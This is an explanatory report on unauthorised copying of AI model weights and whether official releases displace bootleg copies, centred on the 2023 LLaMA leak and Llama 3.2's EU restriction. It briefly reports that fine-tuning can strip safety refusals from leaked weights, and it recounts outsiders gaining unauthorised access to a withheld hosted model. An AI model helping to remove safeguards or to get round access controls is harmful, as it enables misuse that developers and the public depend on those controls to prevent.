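# Unauthorised redistribution of AI model weights, and how official releases displace it

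## Model weights, restricted access and what counts as an unauthorised copy

Unauthorised redistribution of AI model weights is the sharing of a trained model's files without its developer's permission. In the best-known case, copies of Meta's language model LLaMA spread online in 2023, about a week after Meta began offering it to selected researchers. Developers have responded to such copies with takedown notices, which formally ask a website to remove material, and some have later published the model, or a better one, themselves. One argument for publishing is that an official release draws users away from the unofficial copies, informally called bootlegs. That claim is hard to test without defining what counts as an unauthorised copy and what it would mean for one to go away.

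### What weights are, and why the files are enough

A language model's weights are billions of numbers set during training. To produce text, software converts the incoming words into numbers and combines them with the weights to predict what comes next. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the weights in small steps until the predictions are good, and the developer then saves them to disk. Nearly all the expense of making the model goes into producing those files. The software that runs the model is short by comparison and often public. Meta, for example, published its code for running LLaMA but restricted access to the weights.

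*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI, calls access to the weights "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". This slightly overstates the case. Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), say only that in some cases, though not all, a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. Someone with the files still lacks the training data, and needs some know-how and a computer with enough memory. The know-how is probably the smallest obstacle. Many of the first people to try the leaked LLaMA thought it wrote badly, but the independent researcher shawwn traced this to the default settings for choosing each next word, changed a few of them, and got text he thought very close to that of OpenAI's GPT-3.

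Anyone who can run a model can also change it. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, takes far less computing than the original training and can alter safeguards as well as skills. A model refuses dangerous requests largely because of its weights, so more training can undo the refusals. The files also do not include any filters the developer ran on its own servers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the research by more than a hundred experts, judge safeguards "much easier to remove" from models whose weights are public. A thief who removed the safeguards could pass on identical copies of the altered version while keeping their own. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns of a model being stripped of its restrictions and redistributed at scale.

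### File sizes and quantisation

Multiplying the number of a model's weights, also called parameters, by the bytes each one takes up gives the size of its files. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes four models with 6.7, 13.0, 32.5 and 65.2 billion parameters, or 117.4 billion in all. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, these parameters take up about 235 GB. That is close to the 240 GB that the programmer Simon Willison reports for the download of all four models in *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*.

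Few home computers have enough memory for the largest of these models at full size. Quantisation makes a model smaller by storing each weight in fewer bits. In a simple four-bit scheme, the software takes a small block of weights, finds their range, and divides it into 16 evenly spaced levels. It stores the number of the nearest level for each weight, along with one scale factor for the whole block, which it uses to turn the level numbers back into approximate weights. Using four bits instead of sixteen would cut LLaMA's 235 GB to about 59 GB.

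The scale factors also take up space, so real files are slightly larger. The instructions for llama.cpp's *quantize*, part of a free program for running models on ordinary computers, list 4.5 bits per weight for a basic four-bit format. That is 28% of the original size, or about 66 GB for the whole LLaMA set. The overhead is proportionally larger at lower precision. *llama 65b GGUF*, a repackaged copy of the largest LLaMA offered in two-bit to eight-bit versions, describes a two-bit format in which every 16 weights share a scale and a minimum value of four bits each. These add half a bit per weight, and a small amount of other data brings the total to 2.5625 bits per weight.

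Rounding lowers a model's quality slightly. Quality is usually measured by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. In an older table from llama.cpp, four-bit storage raised the perplexity of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from 5.91 to 6.16, and that of the 13-billion model from 5.25 to 5.39. The four-bit 13-billion model therefore predicts text better than the original 7-billion model, yet takes 6.8 GB rather than 13 GB. By April 2023, the programmer Justine (2023) had reported that the next size up took 20 GB and should run comfortably on a PC with 32 GB of memory.

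The largest of the newer models are too big for this trick. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI has published a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. These would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, which is still far more than any laptop's memory. A company with a rack of servers could run such a model from its files, but a hobbyist could do little more than store them.

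### Degrees of access

Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models published with their data and code, without limits on use. Four arrangements matter for copying.

Under a hosted service, the weights stay on the developer's machines. Users send text and receive text, and some services also let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the resulting weights. Outsiders can copy the weights only by breaking in. A developer can instead review applications from individual researchers and send the weights to those it accepts, as Meta did with the first LLaMA. A gated download is less restrictive. The user accepts terms or fills in a form and can then download the weights, often without anyone at the company reviewing the request. An open download skips this step, though the weights may carry a licence. Models that the public can download,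 gated or not, are called open-weight.

The seven-level scale goes straight from fine-tuning on the developer's servers to weights available for download, with no separate level for release to approved researchers or for gated downloads. In both of these arrangements, the developer has already given the files to outsiders and relies on their promise not to share them further. A hosted service relies on security instead, while an open download needs hardly any.

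### Where copies live

Most public weights sit on model hubs, websites that host model files for anyone to download, and the main one is Hugging Face. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), reported that it had more than 3 million models and 18 million users when Nvidia agreed to buy the company in September 2026. A hub can delete a file when someone complains, but a file shared by torrent has no central host that can remove it, because the people downloading it also send pieces of it to one another. The file stays available for as long as some of them stay connected.

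A mirror is a copy on a server the developer doesn't own. Mirroring files this large used to be expensive because hosting companies generally charge for every gigabyte downloaded. In 2023, shawwn put LLaMA on a storage service without this fee and had a full mirror running in 90 minutes.

### Five kinds of unauthorised copy

People use "leak" for many kinds of events, so sorting copies by how the weights got out makes it easier to see what an official release could change.

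Stolen private weights come from a developer that never meant to share them with outsiders. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, not counting leaks by people who had permission to hold the files. A later incident at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, comes close. In November 2026 it told customers that a breach in early October had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, specifies that the material included incomplete model weights, and adds that the company first said it had found no sign of access to customers' models. Neither account mentions anyone publishing the files. An intruder who takes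 weights to use or sell has good reason to keep them private, so a theft may never produce a public copy.

When an approved recipient passes weights on without permission, the first transfer was still legitimate. *Runaway LLaMA* describes the 2023 leak as a case of this kind. Meta gave the model to researchers who requested it and agreed to a noncommercial licence, and within a week it was on the message board 4chan, without anyone having to breach security.

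Developers sometimes publish weights early or by mistake. For example, an employee might make a repository public a day before the announcement, and other people might copy the files before anyone notices. Such copies are less clearly unauthorised than stolen ones, because the downloader may only have clicked a link on the developer's own account.

Some unofficial copies appear after a developer deliberately releases weights and later withdraws them, when someone who already has the weights uploads them again. These copies are the hardest to classify, because the original licence may have allowed every recipient to keep sharing the weights. If so, a re-upload can be lawful even though the developer no longer wants the weights shared.

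Finally, a copy of a public model can be unauthorised if it breaks a licence term. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that anyone may download Kimi K3's weights, but a company that sells access to models as a service and earns over $20 million a year must first negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot AI. A large hosting firm that skipped this agreement would be running an unauthorised copy of weights that others may use freely.

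A permitted mirror can look exactly like an unauthorised copy, and its files may be identical. If the licence allows redistribution, a university can host the weights for its students without asking the developer. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can confirm that two copies are identical, but it cannot show whether either uploader had permission. A count of "unofficial" copies on a hub will therefore include many that no developer objects to, unless whoever does the counting reads the licences.

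### Unauthorised use of a hosted model

In all of these cases, somebody holds the weights. News coverage often groups them with cases in which people gain access to a model without holding its weights. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it was withholding from general release because the model was skilled at finding security flaws. A small group in a private Discord chat was using it the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location from what an earlier breach at another firm had exposed about Anthropic's habits. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported this account, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

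The headline's "leaked" is misleading, because the group was sending requests to a model on somebody else's servers, and no report described it obtaining or publishing the weights. According to The Next Web, Anthropic told reporters that it had no evidence of the access reaching its core systems or going beyond the contractor's environment. Such a statement is provisional early in an investigation, and Fireworks had to revise a similar one within about a month, but later reporting on the case has not contradicted Anthropic's.

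A company that finds intruders using a hosted model can stop them by revoking their credentials or moving the model, but it has no comparable way to stop the use of a file on a stranger's disk. Official release also plays a different role when intruders only have access to a hosted model, because there are no bootleg files in circulation for it to compete with.

### What displacement means

An official release displaces unofficial copies when people who would have run one of those copies run the official version instead. This can happen even if the copies remain available, since every user of a leaked model might switch to the official version while the torrent stays up. Removing copies also doesn't guarantee displacement, because a hub might delete every copy it hosts while people who had already downloaded one keep using it.

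The evidence is fairly one-sided on whether all copies of released weights can be eliminated. Bengio and colleagues conclude that once weights are available for public download, nobody can roll back all the copies. They also say that removing weights from the big hosting sites puts a significant barrier in front of casual malicious users. Removal limits use by making the copies harder to find, but a motivated person can still get the weights from anyone who kept them.

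A fall in the unofficial share of users is weak evidence that an official release has displaced unofficial copies. Suppose 100 people run a leaked model, and an official release then attracts 900 new users. The unofficial share drops from 100% to 10%, though nobody has switched. The number of users displaced is the number who would now be using unofficial copies if the developer had released nothing, minus the number who use them now. Nobody can observe the first number, so any estimate of displacement depends on a guess about it.

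How well we can guess whether an official release drew users away from a leaked model depends on what the developer released. A same-model release makes the leaked weights themselves available officially. The unauthorised copy then offers only freedom from the registration form and licence terms, so anyone still choosing it presumably cares about those or never heard about the release. A successor release is a newer model that makes the leaked one less attractive, as Llama 2 did for the first LLaMA in July 2023. Because the two models are different, some people have reasons to keep the old one, such as repeating an earlier experiment. The uploader of *LLaMA 1 65B GGUF* converted the first LLaMA's weights into a file format that came into use only after Llama 2 had appeared, because the old files had become so hard to run with current tools. The effect of a successor release is also harder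 to isolate, because models age quickly and a leaked one would eventually have lost most of its users to somebody's newer model even if its own developer had published nothing. Same-model releases largely avoid this problem.

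## Why restricted models attract unauthorised copies

Someone who wants a particular model can get it from the developer, take an unofficial copy, or settle for a different model. Their choice depends on the value of each option to them, weighed against its drawbacks. Most downloadable weights are free, so the drawbacks that matter are mostly not financial. They include waiting for approval, being ineligible, legal risk, the risk that a stranger has hidden malware in the files, and the effort of finding a copy and getting it to run.

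### A worked example

Suppose a programmer with no university post wants a model that its developer offers only to approved academics. (The numbers are invented.) A working copy is worth 100 points to her, but she isn't eligible for the official one. An unofficial copy takes 30 points of effort and carries 15 points of malware risk and 5 of legal risk, which leaves 50. A weaker model that anyone may download is worth 55 and takes 10 points of effort, which leaves 45. She takes the unofficial copy because it leaves her 5 points better off.

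The developer then publishes the same weights for everyone. Setting up the official copy subtracts 10 points, which leaves a newcomer with 90, far more than the alternatives. The programmer has less reason to switch. She has already put in the effort to set up her copy, and if it contained malware, the harm is probably done. Only the legal risk remains, so keeping her copy leaves her with 95.

| Option | Programmer before the release | Newcomer after it | Programmer after it |
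|---|---|---|---|
| Official copy | Not available | 90 | 90 |
| Unofficial copy | 50 | 50 | 95 |
| Weaker substitute | 45 | 45 | 45 |

She prefers to stay by only 5 points, and a new computer would change her decision, because she would have to set everything up again like any new user. A company with a legal department might choose differently. If it put the legal risk at 30 points rather than 5, the unofficial copy would have been worth 25 points to it, and it would have chosen the weaker substitute from the start. When such a company adopts the official release, it switches from the substitute, so the unofficial copy loses no users.

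### Why one recipient is enough

Restrictions create demand for unauthorised copies, and one person with access can supply everyone, because a copy of the weights works as well as the original and each downloader can pass it on. If a developer approves 1,000 researchers and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing the files, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 5,000 researchers it is over 99%. If careful vetting cuts each person's chance to one in ten thousand, the risk for 1,000 researchers falls to about 10%, but it rises again as the developer approves more people.

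*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers, reached a similar conclusion about music and films long before anyone leaked a language model. It used "darknet" for all the ways people share digital content, from file-sharing networks to copied CDs and borrowed passwords. The engineers expected setbacks for these networks but did not think anyone could get rid of them. According to LWN's *Microsoft examines the Darknet*, they identified searchable global indexes as one of the weak points. A model hub works partly as such an index, so when it removes a copy, finding one takes more effort. In the example above, 10 more points of effort would be enough to make the programmer choose the weaker substitute.

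### Four predictions

The model gives four predictions that case histories and download records can test.

1. New users move quickly to an open official release. They have invested nothing in the unofficial copy, and the official one saves them the search and most of the worry about malware.
2. Existing users move slowly, because their software names the old copy. A program that loads a model usually contains the hub address or file path of one particular copy, and it keeps loading that copy until someone edits the line.
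3. A release that keeps restrictions leaves some demand unmet. A short registration form might cost 5 points and change few people's minds, but a rule that excludes someone outright leaves them where the programmer started, choosing between 50 and 45.
4. Withdrawal sends demand back to copies. Newcomers lose their best option, and so do existing users whose software downloads the official files again whenever they set up a new machine.

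All four assume that the substitute stays the same. If another company published a free model that left its users with 60 points, anyone who had not yet obtained the unofficial copy would prefer the new model, even if the original developer released nothing. The programmer would not switch, because she already has her copy and keeps 95 points by using it.

### Eligibility rules and non-commercial terms

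Refusing an applicant access to a model can lead them to a copy. On Hugging Face's forum, a user called Ricardo wrote that he had been denied access to Llama 2 with no reason given and no way to appeal, although he considered his intended use legitimate. Someone replied recommending the ungated copies from Unsloth, a company that makes tools for fine-tuning, and described their content as "basically the same". In another thread, *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user had got the model from Meta's website but could not get it from its Hugging Face page. The person who replied explained that Meta's staff decide each request by hand, and also pointed to other available copies.

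These are anecdotes, so we can't use them to estimate how many refused applicants take the advice. But they suggest that some of the demand for unauthorised copies comes from people the developer had no firm reason to exclude. These people can't predict whether or when they will get the official copy, and an ungated copy on the same website removes that uncertainty.

Non-commercial terms probably give companies little reason to seek unauthorised copies. A company that isn't allowed to use a model commercially gains no rights by downloading it from somebody else. It could break the terms just as easily with the official files, so an unofficial copy helps only by keeping the company's name off the developer's list. The more natural response is to choose another model with a less restrictive licence. Similarly, Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) requires a company whose products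 had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to request a separate licence, and a company that size is unlikely to turn to an unauthorised copy instead.

### Exclusion by place: Llama 3.2 in the European Union

In July 2024 Meta said it would release a model for images, audio and video as well as text, but not in the European Union. Its spokesperson Kate McLaughlin blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to RightsTech's *Meta won’t release its multimodal Llama AI model in the EU* (2024). The Llama 3.2 vision models, which take images and text and produce text, followed on 25 September. The terms on Meta's official download page, *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, withhold the licence's rights to these models from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Hugging Face also displayed a notice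 that Meta had disallowed downloads from the EU, as Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* recorded at the time. The smaller text-only models remained available in the EU.

The licence and the download block exclude different people. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based outside the EU may have developers in its EU office work with the models. An engineer in the Paris office of an American company therefore had permission to use the weights but, going by the notice, could not download them from Meta's page on the hub while in Paris. People in the EU may also use products that others have built on the models, but they lack the right to run, modify or share the weights themselves.

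On the day of the release, the Hugging Face user alpindale uploaded copies of the version trained to follow instructions, *Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct* (2024), and the base model, *Llama-3.2-11B-Vision* (2024). Unsloth AI also hosts a mirror, *Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct*. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, distributes the vision models too. Its page reproduces Meta's licence agreement and shows a count of 4.5 million, apparently downloads, with no breakdown by country.

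Not all of these copies are bootlegs. Meta allows licensees to redistribute the weights if they include the agreement and display the words "Built with Llama". Someone in the United States could probably host a mirror lawfully, but someone living in Lyon who downloaded the same file would have no licence to use it. The upload histories don't show whether the uploaders were trying to help Europeans, and an ungated mirror is just as useful to someone in Brazil who is waiting for Meta's approval.

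Some Europeans wanted the models. Molnar-Kalo, in *Request for Compliance with EU Regulations and provision of Llama 3.2 Vision*, asked Meta to open them to EU residents. On Reddit, participants in *Can Llama3.2 Vision be used by researchers in europe?* discussed the risk of using them anyway. One thought Meta would probably not sue a European researcher who published work using the models. Another, Jamais_Vu206, called such use software piracy but was convinced that Meta would leave individuals alone, and doubted that anyone could build a business on it. This is only a handful of people discussing what they might do, but it fits the worked example, where a small legal risk leaves the copy attractive to an individual but a large one drives a company to a substitute.

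In August 2026 Meta still listed the EU restriction for the multimodal models in Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4, but it released a newer multimodal model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets people anywhere use, change and redistribute the model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters, meant to run on users' own machines. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed the "clean" licence as an improvement on Llama's "janky" ones. Europeans still running a Llama 3.2 mirror now have a licensed alternative from the same company, but it came almost two years after Llama 3.2, and many had probably moved to another developer's model by then.

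### What people look for when choosing a model

A survey from April and May 2026 suggests that most users don't care strongly about getting a model from its developer. If they did, an official release would have an advantage even when it was no easier to obtain. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in software on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They asked how important various kinds of information were when choosing a model.

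| Information | Publishers rating it critical | Users rating it critical |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 51.2% | 40.3% |
| Documentation | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Licence | 48.8% | 34.7% |
| Which model it derives from | 48.8% | 25.0% |
| Benchmark results | 22.0% | 26.4% |
| Download statistics | 22.0% | 13.9% |
| Known organisation | 9.8% | 12.5% |
| Likes and other signs of popularity | 2.4% | 8.3% |

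A mirror of a model has the same size and benchmark results as the official version, and anyone can copy the documentation. The official version's main advantages are a clear licence and a known publisher, and respondents cared more about the licence. Among their three biggest worries, 23.2% of users named breaking a licence and 18.9% named security flaws in the weights or code. More of them, 42.1%, worried that a model would not perform as claimed, but that gives them no reason to prefer the official version, since an identical copy performs the same.

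The publisher's name mattered more when respondents checked what a model was built on. For this, 48.0% of publishers and 24.2% of users relied on the organisation's reputation, while only 24.0% and 14.7% inspected the weights or carried out a manual audit. People may give the source little thought when comparing models but rely on it when they need assurance. The survey covered choices between models, not between copies of one model, and only 5 to 7% of the people invited took part. It supports the modest conclusion that official status alone won't attract many users, so an official release also has to be convenient and clearly licensed.

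### Natural experiments from television

The closest measurements of displacement come from television, where companies have abruptly removed or added legal sources while pirated copies stayed available. After a pricing dispute with Apple, the American network NBC's programmes disappeared from the iTunes store on 1 December 2007. In *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers*, Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues (2010) tracked daily downloads of older episodes through Mininova, a popular index of files shared by BitTorrent. They compared the two weeks before the removal with the two weeks after it, and used programmes from ABC, CBS and Fox, which stayed on iTunes, to estimate how downloads would have changed without the removal.

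After NBC's programmes were removed from iTunes, piracy of them rose 11.4% more than piracy of the other networks' programmes (95% confidence interval 3.4% to 19.4%). The removal is the likely cause, because the two groups had followed similar trends before it and did not diverge in this way during the same weeks of 2008. The increase was 27 downloads per episode per day. Danaher and colleagues put the total at about 48,000 a day, though multiplying 27 by the 1,683 episodes gives about 45,000. Both totals are about twice the 23,000 episodes a day that NBC had been selling on iTunes.

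Their explanation is that most of the effort of piracy comes at the start. A viewer has to learn to use BitTorrent, and perhaps overcome some scruples, but after that each further episode takes almost no effort or money, so people who switched took more than they used to buy. The margin of error is wide enough that the true increase in piracy could have been smaller than the lost sales. Still, the explanation fits what happened when NBC returned to iTunes in September 2008. Piracy of its programmes fell by an estimated 7.7% relative to the other networks', which was less than the earlier rise and not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence that people who leave an official source are slow to come back, because the return coincided with the start of the new television season, which made the figures noisy.

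NBC's departure also increased the supply of pirated copies. In the following two weeks, 147 of its older episodes, including whole seasons of *Xena: Warrior Princess*, became available on Mininova for the first time, while none from the other networks did. Withdrawing a model might likewise prompt people to upload copies that nobody had needed before.

The second experiment tested the opposite change, the addition of a legal source. It is closer to an official release of weights because that source was free. On 6 July 2009 ABC began adding programmes to Hulu, a streaming site supported by advertising. In *Understanding Media Markets in the Digital Age* (2015), Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues compared nine ABC series that joined Hulu with 62 series whose availability there did not change. They tracked the five most recent episodes of each series for four weeks before and after that date.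 Average pirated downloads fell by 41% for the nine series and 22.5% for the rest. After adjusting for differences between episodes, they estimated that joining Hulu cut piracy by about 18%.

That estimate is uncertain because only nine series were affected. Its p-value is 0.13, meaning a difference at least this large would turn up about 13% of the time if Hulu had no effect. Narrower windows around the date gave similar estimates with p-values below 0.1, and the same dates in 2008 showed almost no difference. Hulu probably reduced piracy, but most of the pirated downloads continued even though a free and legal version was available.

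In *The Effect of Subscription Video-on-Demand on Piracy*, a telecommunications company gave 45 days of free films and programmes to randomly selected households that had used BitTorrent. On average, they were as likely to use BitTorrent as before. TorrentFreak's *Netflix Is Not Going to Kill Piracy, Research Suggests* adds that the probability fell by 18% in households whose tastes matched what was on offer, but that on average the service covered only 12% of what people wanted to watch. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking* found that blocking pirate sites most affected people without strong ties to either legal or pirate sources. Both results suggest that newcomers are easier to win over than committed users, and that a release has to offer what people were pirating.

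Substitutes can meet the demand too. When Indonesia's main telecommunications company blocked Netflix in 2016, searches for pirated films and programmes rose 19.7% relative to 40 Asian countries where Netflix remained available, according to *The Effect of Over-the-Top Media Services on Piracy Search*. The gap disappeared once other streaming services arrived, as the University of Houston's *Going “Over-the-Top”* reports. Someone shut out of one model may likewise be content with another.

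### Where the comparison with television fails

Viewers who give up piracy for iTunes have to pay, and those who switch to Hulu have to watch advertisements. Once a model is openly released, the official and unofficial copies are usually both free, so an open release should win over more newcomers than iTunes or Hulu did. But the files are usually identical, so someone who already has a working copy would not get better quality by replacing it. An unofficial copy may even suit them better if somebody has quantised the weights to fit a laptop and the developer has published only the full-size files.

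Television viewers also choose a source again with every episode, so a new legal source has many chances to attract them. A model's user may download it once and run it for a year without appearing in download counts again. The television estimates measure new downloads, so they are better evidence about people who have yet to choose a copy than about those who already have one.

The initial effort of piracy is also different. When mirrors sit on the same hub as the official model, anyone who can download one can download the other, without learning new software and with little sense of doing anything illicit. Switching to a mirror after a withdrawal, and switching back, should therefore be easier than switching between iTunes and BitTorrent was. The television results are a better guide when the copies exist only as torrents.

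## The LLaMA leak of 2023 and the release of Llama 2

The leaked LLaMA was available only as a torrent for about a day. Then people began uploading it to Hugging Face, where it was as easy to download as any other model. Meta responded first with takedown requests and, four and a half months later, with Llama 2, a better model that almost anyone could download. Many projects built on LLaMA soon moved to Llama 2. But Llama 2 was a different set of weights, and some demand for the original weights continued for years.

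### From approved researchers to 4chan

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company limited the licence to noncommercial research and would judge applications case by case. It invited applications from academics, industry research laboratories, and people affiliated with government and civil society organisations. Meta had trained comparatively small models on a great deal of text so that researchers without large computing budgets could study a capable model. Their small size later made the leaked files useful to hobbyists too.

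Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) reports that a user called llamanon posted the torrent on 4chan's technology board on a Thursday evening, which would be 2 March. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* says it was posted on Friday, but the difference may be due to time zones. Someone then opened a pull request, a public proposal to change a project's files, asking Meta to add the torrent link to its LLaMA repository on GitHub. Anyone reading the repository's pull requests could find the torrent, whether or not Meta accepted the change.

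### The download link inside the torrent

Shawn Presser, a researcher who publishes as shawwn, started downloading the LLaMA torrent. He later told The Verge that the download was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained the leaker's personal download link from Meta, apparently included by accident. The link still worked and fetched the weights directly from Meta's servers. Presser was experimenting with the model within about half an hour. He then published a script that used the link and announced it on Twitter.

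Meta closed the link within two hours. Until then, its own servers were supplying the model to anyone who ran the script.

As Presser understood the system, Meta generated a separate link for each person it approved, so it could probably identify the leaker by finding the matching link in its records. Being traceable might deter some people from leaking a model, but tracing the leaker doesn't help recover a model that has already leaked.

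The link stopped working at around two in the morning, and Presser moved the files to R2, Cloudflare's storage service, which charged no download fees. He had learned how expensive it was to distribute a large model when he shared a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 for a chess project. At an illustrative download fee of five cents a gigabyte, sending one full set of LLaMA's files would cost about $12, and sending a thousand sets would cost about $12,000.

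Presser's published instructions confirm the total size of about 235 GB, and successive versions record download speeds. An early version describes the link to Meta's servers, and later ones describe his mirror.

| Source of the files | Approximate speed | Time for all four models |
|---|---|---|
| Torrent, on 4 March | 11 MB per second | 6 hours |
| Meta's servers, through the leaked link | 200 MB per second | 19 minutes |
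| Presser's mirror | 40 MB per second | 98 minutes |

He estimated the six hours for the torrent from its speed that day. This conflicts with the 16 hours he mentioned to The Verge, though torrents often get faster as more people finish downloading and start sharing. His announcement had more than 140,000 views by 6 March. Nobody has published a count of downloads, but he assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the model.

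### Presser's reasons

Presser thought individual programmers should be able to experiment with the same tools as professional researchers. He accepted that open access might become dangerous within ten years. When people asked whether he would want strangers experimenting with nuclear weapons in their basements, he answered, "No, but we're not there yet." He pointed out that people had also called the largest GPT-2 model dangerous in 2019, and that hardly anyone cared about it four years later.

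He also argued that his mirror made little difference, because the torrent wasn't going away and determined people could get the files anyway. He was probably right about determined people. But his mirror was several times faster than the torrent and required no torrent software, and small savings in effort attract casual users.

His view of the model also changed quickly. When he wrote the instructions, he doubted that LLaMA was as good as OpenAI's models, and he was unimpressed that the second-largest version seemed unable to identify Captain Picard. By 6 March he had fixed the settings and was calling the release a likely milestone. He still expected the benefits to outweigh the harms by at least ten to one, partly because misusing a language model takes talent and time that he thought bad actors tend to lack. The files were out by then, so he could not have acted on a different conclusion.

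He wrote that knowingly using someone else's private link might be illegal, but that Meta would damage its reputation among researchers if it pursued people for trying the model. But he warned that anyone who sold access to LLaMA should expect to hear from Meta's lawyers.

### Meta's response and its critics

Meta did not deny the leak. It told reporters that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. According to Fortune (2023), it said it would continue its open research. Meanwhile, it asked hosts to remove the copies. *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* (Cox) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, cautioned users against uploading the weights. On 20 March Meta also sent GitHub a copyright notice against a repository whose script downloaded LLaMA from a mirror,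 and GitHub complied the next day.

Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all". Most of the public still had no proper access to the model, while any malicious person who looked for it could get it. *Runaway LLaMA* makes a similar point about researchers, using the example of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that a Stanford team had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The team held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. Once a model has leaked, the remaining restrictions mostly affect people who follow the rules, which is a reason to consider an official release even if it would draw no users away from the leaked copies.

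Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley drew nearly the opposite lesson. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg published by the US Senate (2023) on 6 June, they called the leak predictable and said Meta appeared to have done little to restrict what LLaMA would do. For example, ChatGPT refused to write a message pretending to be someone's son asking for money, while LLaMA wrote it. The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on its own servers. Keeping the model on Meta's servers would have prevented this kind of leak, but it would also have ruled out much of the research Meta wanted to encourage, because researchers can't freely examine or alter a model without access to its weights.

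### How the copies became easy to use

Meta's original files were in its own format, and the code that came with them needed a powerful graphics card. Volunteers soon converted the files to the format used by Transformers, Hugging Face's software library for running models, so that programs built on it could load them. *Meta's LLaMA 4-bit chatbot guide for language model hackers and engineer* (cedrickchee, 2023) records that by 9 March, less than a week after the original torrent appeared, a torrent of converted weights was available, along with instructions for a four-bit version that could run on graphics cards with as little as 6 GB of memory.

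The next step was to run LLaMA without a graphics card. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released the first version of *llama.cpp* (2023), which was meant to run LLaMA on a MacBook using four-bit weights. He warned in the description that he had "hacked" it together in an evening and had no idea whether it worked correctly. It did work, and in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) describes running the 7-billion-parameter model on his laptop that night and the 13-billion one the next morning.

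Within days people had it running on much weaker devices, though very slowly. Artem Andreenko got the smallest model working on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, at about ten seconds per token (a word or a piece of one). At that speed, a 100-word reply would take over 20 minutes. Anish Thite's phone needed 26 seconds per token. By contrast, a user quoted by Presser was running the largest model, stored in eight bits per weight, on a single graphics card rented for $1.50 an hour.

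All this work made the unofficial copies more convenient than the official files. Researchers approved by Meta still had to convert the weights they received, while people who took an unofficial copy could get one that was ready to run. *LLaMA model* (2023), a page of instructions for a program that lets people chat with models on their own computers, recommended downloading converted weights directly from an unofficial Hugging Face account. This version of the page dates from 17 July 2023, the day before Meta released Llama 2.

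### Delta weights

LLaMA's licence did not let people who fine-tuned the model share the result, because it consisted mostly of Meta's work. Some of them instead published only the changes they had made, known as delta weights.

The best-known example is Vicuna, a chatbot announced on 30 March 2023 by LMSYS, a research group centred on the University of California, Berkeley. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the group fine-tuned LLaMA on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, at a cost of about $300 for the 13-billion-parameter version. LMSYS published the difference between each of Vicuna's weights and the corresponding LLaMA weight. If fine-tuning changed a weight from 0.0310 to 0.0325, for example, LMSYS would publish 0.0015. A user who had LLaMA's weights could add the differences to them to get Vicuna's. Without the original weight, 0.0015 is useless, because it could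 equally be the difference between 0.2000 and 0.2015.

A delta saves no space, since it contains one number for every weight. Rebuilding the model also takes more memory than running it, because the simplest method loads the LLaMA weights and the delta at once. According to the instructions for FastChat, LMSYS's software for chat models, this required about 30 GB for the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and 60 GB for the 13-billion-parameter one, though people with less memory could use a slower method. The user's copy of LLaMA also had to be converted correctly, or the rebuilt model could fail to work properly.

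FastChat states that LMSYS used deltas "to comply with the LLaMA model license". In form, the deltas did comply, because LMSYS was not distributing Meta's weights, and a researcher with Meta's approval could download the delta and add it to the official files without breaking the terms. The European Open Source AI Index, a database that rates how open models are, lists another chatbot, StableVicuna, that was published in the same way.

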